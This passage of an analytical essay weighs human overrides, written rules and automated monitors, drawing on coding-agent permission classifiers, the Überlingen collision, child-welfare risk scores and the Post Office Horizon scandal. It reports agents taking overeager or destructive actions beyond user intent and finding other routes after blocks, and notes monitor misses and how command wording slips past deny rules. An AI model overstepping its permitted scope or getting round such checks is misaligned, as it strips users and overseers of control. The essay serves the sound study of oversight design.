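However, these users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and some people choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more severe harm even if people were the better reviewers. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

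It is therefore decent evidence that auto mode did not cause a surge of serious accidents, and weaker evidence that it prevented any.

### What a false alarm costs

Every command that the tester study scored was dangerous, so a monitor that blocked everything would have got a perfect score. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. When they gave Claude Code's classifier a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1. But the stronger model had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

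According to Anthropic's March post, the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but its false alarm rate was 8.5%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are harmful, adding the second stage releases about 809 more harmless actions per 10,000 and misses roughly one more harmful one. That is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

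At the same base rate, the full classifier would block about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Letting all the blocks stand still does less expected harm if a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a person has approved the action, that threshold rises to only about 6 when the reviewer is as unreliable as the testers. With the reviewer from the coding example, it rises to about 16, assuming independent errors.

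All these thresholds are low for a coding agent. Anthropic says that a false alarm leads to a single retry, in which the agent usually finds another way. Losing a production database is worse than 16 retries. This argument supports the default better than the tester study does, because it holds even if people are fairly good reviewers and most of the monitor's objections are wrong. It would fail if harmful actions were so rare, or reviewers so good, that the monitor's lone objections were almost never right.

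The case for letting the objection stand also depends on false alarms doing little harm, which isn't always true. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's monitor with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The monitor denied 7, and the agent found a safer route in 4 of those cases but had to stop and ask the user in the other 3. If the user is asleep, the agent can lose a night's work waiting for an answer. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen Code, another coding agent, often left tasks unfinished after its attempts to write to its memory files were denied.

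Other figures suggest that false alarms may be more common outside Anthropic's own traffic, though they measure different things. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, which blocked 3.9% of 102 harmless tasks that each closely resembled a dangerous one. Cursor's monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. At Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions include a denial. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but the number of denials does not show how many were justified.

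### When the request leaves out the limits

A monitor can have a very low false alarm rate on ordinary traffic because most ordinary actions are easy to judge. Yang and colleagues chose harder cases, running Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately vague software operations tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own files.

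Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted limits and 19 of the 52 that stayed within them, so a block was very weak evidence that an action was forbidden. The odds that an action was permitted were about 2.2 to 1 (52 to 24) before the check and about 1.7 to 1 (19 to 11) after a block. Across the three products, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the monitors blocked forbidden actions more often than permitted ones.

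Poor judgement does not explain all of this. Of the 143 forbidden actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. No reviewer with only that information could have applied those limits. Anthropic's engineers had noticed a related problem in March. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

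Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, specifying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the monitors judge the same actions again:

| | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the limits were unstated, neither a stronger model nor more information about the files and jobs involved consistently reduced misses. The improvement from stating the limits is somewhat inflated, since Yang and colleagues took them from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would omit some limits or get them wrong.

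The experiment supports the claim that monitors are measurable. Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of one added statement by replaying the same actions with nothing else changed, which is hard to do with people because they remember their earlier decisions. But the replays are also evidence against perfect consistency. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, then 10, then 16. Because of this kind of unpredictability, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, prefers a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to files and the network in a fixed way.

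Finally, Yang and colleagues had the agents redo all 128 tasks from the beginning with the limits stated. None of the three agents proposed a forbidden action, so the monitors had nothing to catch. Most of the harm in this test came from something the user would have known but had not written down.

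## The case for giving a person the last word

The main practical reason to let a person overrule an AI monitor is that users often have information about an action that the monitor hasn't been given, such as which files an agent may delete. Two other arguments apply even if people are no more accurate than monitors. Someone has to answer for a decision that does harm, and software cannot. Anyone the decision affects also has a claim to be heard by a person who can understand them.

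### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

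Meehl was sceptical of human judgement. His book reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. A broken leg justifies overriding the formula because anyone can check it and it makes the outcome nearly certain. Few hunches are that easy to check or that conclusive, and a clinician who thinks every third patient is such an exception will probably do worse than the formula.

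The coding example suggests how much a decisive fact is worth. Its monitor flags 495 harmless commands and 90 harmful ones, so the odds that a flagged command is harmless are 5.5 to 1. The person's approval raises them to about 18 to 1. Even approval from a reviewer who missed just 10% of harmful commands would raise them only to about 54 to 1.

A reviewer's knowledge can matter more than how carefully they review. Suppose the flagged command deletes a database that the developer knows she made that morning as a disposable copy. If such a fact is 50 times as likely to be true of a harmless command as of a harmful one, the odds that the command is harmless rise to 275 to 1. Blocking it would then make sense only if a miss were more than 275 times as bad as a false alarm.

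The developer could instead have told the monitor about the copy beforehand. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted limits to each request, the monitors made far fewer errors of both kinds, and a written statement works even when the developer is asleep. But people write down only the facts they expect to matter, and the developer may not think to mention the copy until the monitor blocks the command. Claude Code lifts most blocks only if the user names the action and its danger. This rule suits broken-leg cases fairly well, because a general feeling that the command is fine isn't enough to lift the block.

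### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best field evidence that people catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

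If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still dismiss the call if a supervisor agrees. In this example, the tool is the monitor, a false alarm is an unnecessary investigation, and a miss is a child left in danger.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and with what the workers had done. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families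 already under investigation.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Of the calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

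They took the tool into account. After its introduction, the investigation rate for calls whose correct score was in the mandatory range rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. Their decisions also reflected more than caution. Social workers who visited the families with scores of 11–15 opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest.

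The evidence that workers can spot and dismiss false alarms is much weaker. The difference between 43% and 34% is modest, and most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from dismissing them. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a "mistaken" label only means that the correct score fell below the threshold.

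The study also compares workers with a corrected version of the same tool, so it cannot show whether they would notice when a correctly calculated score was wrong. Some scores changed in the recalculation because the records had changed since the call, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated score, workers would look better at spotting hidden risk than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

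De-Arteaga and colleagues' explanation for the workers' success fits Meehl's argument. The workers heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records and see the correct values where the tool had received zeros. They had also learned to do the job without a score. The professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study had much less knowledge of their own. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether call workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well, which matters a great deal for any organisation that expects to keep using its monitor after its current staff leave.

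### Someone to hold responsible

A court can question a person about a decision and an employer can dismiss them for it, but neither can do the same to a monitor. Holding people responsible may also improve their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

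A person given the last word may be blamed for a decision they had little control over. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use the system.

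This weakens the argument for giving a person the last word on every action. Somebody should be answerable for what a monitor does, but that could be the organisation that installed it. If a bank's monitor blocks a payment without human involvement, the bank can still compensate the customer. Holding an individual responsible as well is useful only when that person could realistically have decided otherwise.

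### A claim to be heard

Even when a monitor is very accurate, people can be treated unfairly if nobody will listen to their explanation. Taki Allen could have told the staff at Kenwood High School about his crisps, but the first people to approach him were armed police officers.

Software applies the same criteria to everyone and may be unable to consider a circumstance its designers left out. Green cites the view that individual justice therefore requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context, but also the view that a general right to human decisions may be unwise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes a middle course by giving people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

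A dozen of the policies that Green surveyed let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green considers this a weak protection because the request has to come from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

This argument is strongest when a monitor accuses someone or denies them something they need, and weak when a coding agent has to retry a command. It also requires more than a human reviewer, because the person affected needs to be heard by someone with the power to change the outcome. The safety staff at Kenwood reached the right answer from the camera footage, but they did not hear from Allen either.

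### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The company that supplies such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

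These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this amending law entered into force on 27 July. Under the law, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

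Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but for most systems it does not set a default for what happens to a disputed action if nobody uses that power. Its wording seems compatible both with a system that acts immediately unless somebody stops it and with one that waits for approval.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the both-must-object rule with a second person added. Suppose the system had the error rates of the monitor in the coding example, each reviewer had the error rates of the person in that example, and all their errors were independent. Acting on every match would find 90 of 100 wanted people and wrongly identify 495 of 9,900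 others. With the two confirmations, the police would find only 44 of the wanted people but would almost never act against the wrong person.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. This is a large exception, since a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit is among the worst things a false match can cause.

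The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not offer a legal interpretation, defines human oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. Citing research by Sterz and colleagues, it gives four conditions for oversight to work: the operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

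Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the last condition matters. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme used mismatches in income data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

By this definition, an organisation must measure the results of its oversight to know whether it is meaningful. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that an override button exists, but not whether people press it at the right times.

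Agreement rates don't show whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes either. EDPS cites an audit in which Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which is reassuring only if the tool was right that often. Security screening uses a better method, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. An organisation could insert false flags in the same way and check whether its reviewers release those cases and not others.

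### Whether a reviewer excuses a bad system

Green's broader objection is that human oversight makes it too easy to adopt a bad system. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to correct algorithms, which most experiments suggest people do badly. A government can then praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff and, when someone points out the algorithm's errors, reply that the staff will catch them.

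Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But the only reason to consult the score is that it might change a sentence, and in that case its accuracy matters. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

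The usual reply is that many of these failures happened because the reviewers lacked real authority, time or information. From 2014 to 2019, for example, Polish jobcentres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups to determine how much help each person received. Advisers could formally change the result, but EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Polish case is therefore poor evidence about what advisers could have done with proper support. Allegheny County's call workers had better information and some real authority, and they corrected many of the tool's errors.

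This reply addresses the problem of blame better than that of legitimacy. It is reasonable to hold a reviewer partly responsible if they had the time and power to decide differently. But a well-supported reviewer can still become an excuse for buying a bad monitor. EDPS largely agrees with Green on this. It warns that oversight cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and it recommends that the institution review a system before anyone uses it.

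Real authority also takes time to exercise. A reviewer cannot open the records and talk to the people involved for thousands of actions a day. The reply is therefore most convincing where disputes are few or each one is important enough to justify the work, as at a child-welfare hotline.

### Stopping and approving

"The last word" combines two powers. A person with the power to stop can block an action the monitor has cleared, which gives the either-objects rule. A person with the power to approve can release an action the monitor has blocked, which gives the both-must-object rule. In the coding example, adding the power to stop cuts the monitor's 10 misses to 3, while adding the power to approve raises them to 37. Someone who holds both powers makes the final decision. An organisation that grants both because it believes in human control may not notice that the power to approve weakens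 the monitor's protection.

Microsoft's draft code for its own AI models mainly concerns the power to stop them. The company published the 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is still seeking feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

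If models behave this way, a monitor's objection prevents more harm, because a blocked agent won't look for another route to the same result. False alarms would also do more damage, since the agent would abandon some harmless tasks it could otherwise have finished. Neither effect requires a person to be able to release whatever a monitor has blocked.

The arguments for human control support the two powers to different degrees. The claim to be heard mostly supports the power to approve, because the person with something to explain is usually the one the monitor flagged. Broken-leg facts can justify either power, but in the Allegheny study workers were much better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at dismissing its false alarms. The county's procedure happens to fit this pattern, since a worker can order an investigation alone, whatever the score, but needs a supervisor's agreement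 to dismiss a call the tool has labelled mandatory.

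## The case for a rule written in advance

A child-welfare worker can check a family's records before overruling a risk score, but many disputes leave no time for that. The argument for a written rule is that people deciding under pressure may follow the wrong signal, and if several of them have to act together, they may follow different ones. An organisation that decides beforehand can consider many cases calmly and train everyone to respond the same way. Aviation regulators adopted such a rule after two incidents. In each, one crew obeyed an automated warning and the other obeyed an air traffic controller.

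### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging over southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic alert. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and visual instruction to climb or descend. TCAS was the monitor in this case, and the judgement of a controller in Zurich conflicted with it.

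*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes a controller with very little support. His colleague had gone to rest, as managers had for years allowed on quiet nights. He was working at two screens and trying to arrange a delayed Airbus's landing over a faulty phone system. Because of maintenance work, he also lacked the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through.

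The last 50 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts instructing the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to climb, as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advisory to descend, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
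| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |

Three seconds after the first advisory, the Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again eight seconds before the collision, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

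Either signal alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their cruising altitude, only because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath the Boeing. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the Boeing would have passed at least that far beneath the Tupolev.

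The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite of an advisory therefore moves in the same direction as the other aircraft. In this case the Boeing's advisory was to descend because it was already about 50 feet lower. TCAS can sometimes reverse its advisories when a pilot does the opposite, but the version on these aircraft could do so only once they were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and never got that far apart. The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it and comply.

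The controller had no way of knowing that he was contradicting TCAS. He had no automatic link to the advisories, and his radar, which refreshed every 12 seconds, still showed the Boeing at its old altitude. In his second instruction, he also said the Boeing was to the Tupolev's right when it was to the left.

Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, the crew had no useful information of their own. They had spotted the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but in the dark they could not judge its altitude or path. The BFU accepts that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but adds that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS provides.

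### From contradictory rules to a clear one

The Tupolev's crew had written rules, but the rules contradicted one another. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also ranked obeying air traffic control among the most important protections against a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flight standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory in an annex of mostly technical specifications, but its operating procedures for pilots left them free to use "their best judgement and full authority". The Boeing's crew had clearer instructions and, unlike the Tupolev's crew, had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The BFU listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the understaffing in Zurich.

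ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) recounts a very similar, earlier conflict in Japan. On 31 January 2001, a controller realised that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were on a collision course and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS issued an advisory for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and assumed that the controller had taken it into account, so he descended too. The two aircraft, with 677 people on board, passed about 130 feet apart, though Fullbrook (2002) put the gap at 10 metres (33 feet). The last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people.

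In a report dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision over Überlingen, the Japanese investigators asked for TCAS advisories to take precedence over controllers' instructions. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that the organization wrote to governments in August 2002, asking them to stress that pilots must follow advisories even when a controller contradicts them. ICAO then amended its operating procedures, with effect from 2003.

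Under the present rule, a pilot must follow the advisory promptly unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The ACAS II Bulletin adds that this applies even if the pilot believes they can see the other aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the conflict is over. That part of the rule already existed in 2002, but a controller who had not heard the report could not know that it applied.

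### How well pilots comply

A clear rule does not guarantee obedience. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, by Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL (2022), used a year of radar data from the busiest parts of European airspace to examine 1,176 TCAS advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed only 38% of them and ignored or flew against 58%, according to *What's going on up there?*, a shorter article on the study by the same researchers. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

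These figures probably make pilots look worse than they are. The standard model of a pilot's response allows five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who matches the model exactly would narrowly fail a test at eight seconds. An aircraft that is climbing when told to descend needs even longer. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. However long the advisory lasted, they often failed to correctly follow advisories to climb or descend.

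Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association, IATA, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The 747's captain made the same mistake in excellent visibility over Japan when he trusted his eyes instead of the advisory. The investigators found that, at high speed and altitude, pilots can't practically judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close.

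The coordination argument also applies directly to fewer encounters than Überlingen might suggest. In 912 of the 1,084 encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew had no matching advisory to follow. But a pilot who receives an advisory may not know whether the other crew has one too. A rule that applied only to coordinated encounters would require pilots to find out in the few seconds they have.

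Michalski and Drozdowski found that following TCAS advisories increased the vertical distance between aircraft, while failing to follow them reduced it. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that cases of sharply reduced separation were too rare to support statistically significant conclusions. The best reasons to obey TCAS are therefore how it works and the two cases in which a crew did the opposite of what it advised.

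### Deny and allow rules in coding agents

Software can enforce a written rule that pilots could ignore. An organisation using Claude Code can forbid particular commands in centrally managed settings. Claude Code applies these deny rules before auto mode's monitor, a classifier, checks the command. Anthropic says nothing can override them, not even a user's explicit request.

A written rule can forbid actions that auto mode's classifier would allow, but auto mode limits what a rule can permit. It suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one approving every shell command. It keeps narrow ones, such as a rule approving only the command that runs a project's tests, and the classifier normally doesn't see the commands they approve.

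The coding example can show when each kind of rule is worthwhile. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a class of commands contains *h* harmless commands for every harmful one.

- An allow rule lets the whole class skip the monitor. For each harmful command in the class, this avoids 0.05*h* false alarms but adds 0.9 of a miss, which costs as much as 90 false alarms. The rule is worthwhile only if *h* is above 1,800.
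- A deny rule also blocks the commands that the monitor would have cleared. For each harmful command in the class, this prevents 0.1 of a miss, worth 10 false alarms, and adds 0.95*h* false alarms. The rule is worthwhile only if *h* is below about 10.5.

For any class between those two limits, the monitor should judge each command. The example has 99 harmless commands for every harmful one, so a rule that approved or banned them all would be a bad idea. Running a project's tests could easily be safe enough to allow, and deleting a live database could easily be dangerous enough to ban.

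An over-broad deny rule is also a mistake, but it is easier to notice and correct because it stops people's work and they complain. If an allow rule is too broad, nobody may notice until a harmful command has run. So it is reasonable for Anthropic to trust an organisation's bans more than its permissions, as long as a blocked command can wait. The same preference would not have helped the two crews over Überlingen, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while somebody resolves a disagreement.

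Written rules also apply to the wording of a command, which may not match what their author had in mind. Anthropic warns that a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive option that the author did not anticipate. Cautious users can suspend these rules too, so that almost every shell command goes to the classifier, but each command then waits for a verdict. Similarly, a rule that requires a person's approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared project, does not cover the same command with an option inserted between the two words. A deny rule written the same way would presumably miss it too. A monitor that interprets the whole command is better at catching such variations, so it makes sense to use deny rules alongside it.

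### The presumption that the computer was working

Courts in England and Wales have a broad written default in favour of machines. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a computer's output conflicts with a defendant's account, the court starts by assuming the computer is right.

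The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. That section's repeal took effect in 2000, leaving courts with the presumption that computers work properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that this presumption rested on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, the body that recommends changes to the law.

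There is a practical case for the presumption. Much evidence, including phone records and bank statements, now passes through a computer, and few defendants dispute that the machines worked. The ministry has noted that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down.

The Post Office scandal showed how badly the presumption could fail. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, produced shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated them as missing money and prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for theft and false accounting. Many of them went to prison. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900.

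General reliability is a poor guide in such cases. Suppose that in any month a software fault creates a false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and theft creates a real one in another branch in 1,000. The software is then right about 99.9% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court needs to know how often a reported shortfall is real, but the presumption only concerns whether computers usually work.

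In principle, a defendant could challenge the presumption. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for rebutting it is low. If a challenge succeeds, the prosecution has to prove that the computer evidence is reliable. But a sub-postmaster first needed some evidence of a fault, and that evidence was inside a system they could not inspect. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how anyone in that position could make their case without proper access to the system.

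It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. The Post Office pursued these cases aggressively, and under section 69 it might have found a witness to testify that Horizon worked. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, said the relaxed rule contributed to the miscarriages of justice. According to the Law Society Gazette, the government said the convictions had highlighted the "limitations" of the presumption.

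Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened its call for evidence in January 2025, and the presumption was still in place when the Lords debated it in March 2026. Peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. Several objected that this would leave the presumption in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix". Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, thought ministers had put the wider question in the "too hard to deal with" category. Keir Starmer's government, which issued the call for evidence, ended in 2026, so any wider reform would fall to its successor.

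### When a written rule deserves trust

Under both the TCAS rule and the presumption, people are supposed to side with a machine. The TCAS rule is better partly because it covers one device with one job, and investigators can measure how that device performs. They found that the version involved in the Japanese near miss could not reverse its advisories in such an encounter. Engineers could then fix that weakness, and Europe now requires a version that can reverse them. The presumption covers every computer, so no single error rate could support it. Mason (2025) points out in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that technologists have no accepted presumption that all software is reliable. A narrower rule could be defensible, such as one for a breath-testing device whose error rate is known from regular tests.

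A rule also needs exceptions that people can use with the evidence they have. In principle, the presumption is easier to overcome than the TCAS rule, which lets pilots disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. But pilots can often recognise that danger from their own instruments, such as the ground warnings that the Tupolev's manual ranked above TCAS. Sub-postmasters needed information held by the organisation prosecuting them. The right to challenge a computer's output would be much more useful if whoever relied on that output had to disclose the system's known faults. Deny rules in Claude Code allow no exception during a dispute, but an administrator can change them afterwards, which is usually soon enough for a blocked command.

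The presumption also lacks the best justification for deciding in advance, which is that there is no time to investigate. Pilots have seconds to respond to a TCAS alert, but a criminal case lasts long enough for an expert to examine the software.

Finally, somebody has to check whether the rule still works. EUROCONTROL has treated disregarded advisories as one of its five main operational risks, and IATA planned to add measures of compliance to its data service for airlines in 2025. The presumption had no comparable monitoring, and only a national scandal prompted a review. Probable Futures, in its response to the ministry, recommends continuous monitoring of any reforms that follow. A company with a coding agent could record every command that a written rule blocks or approves, and have someone other than the rule's author check a sample each month.

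## The case for a third opinion, and the case for going ahead meanwhile

A pilot has seconds to settle a disagreement with a computer, while a criminal court has months. Most disputes over a monitor's flag fall in between, so there is time to ask somebody else. When two checkers disagree about whether an action is harmful, one of them is wrong, and a third opinion is the obvious way to find out which. But another review takes time and money, and most lone flags are false, so it may be better to let the action go ahead and check it afterwards. Even an organisation that always asks for a third opinion has to decide what happens to the action in the meantime.

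### A second person breaks the tie

The best-tested way of using a third opinion is the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, but the second person judges only the cases where their vote matters.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used 10 existing datasets of 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had judged it without the AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was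 more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The difference comes from how each method handles disagreements between the first person and the AI:

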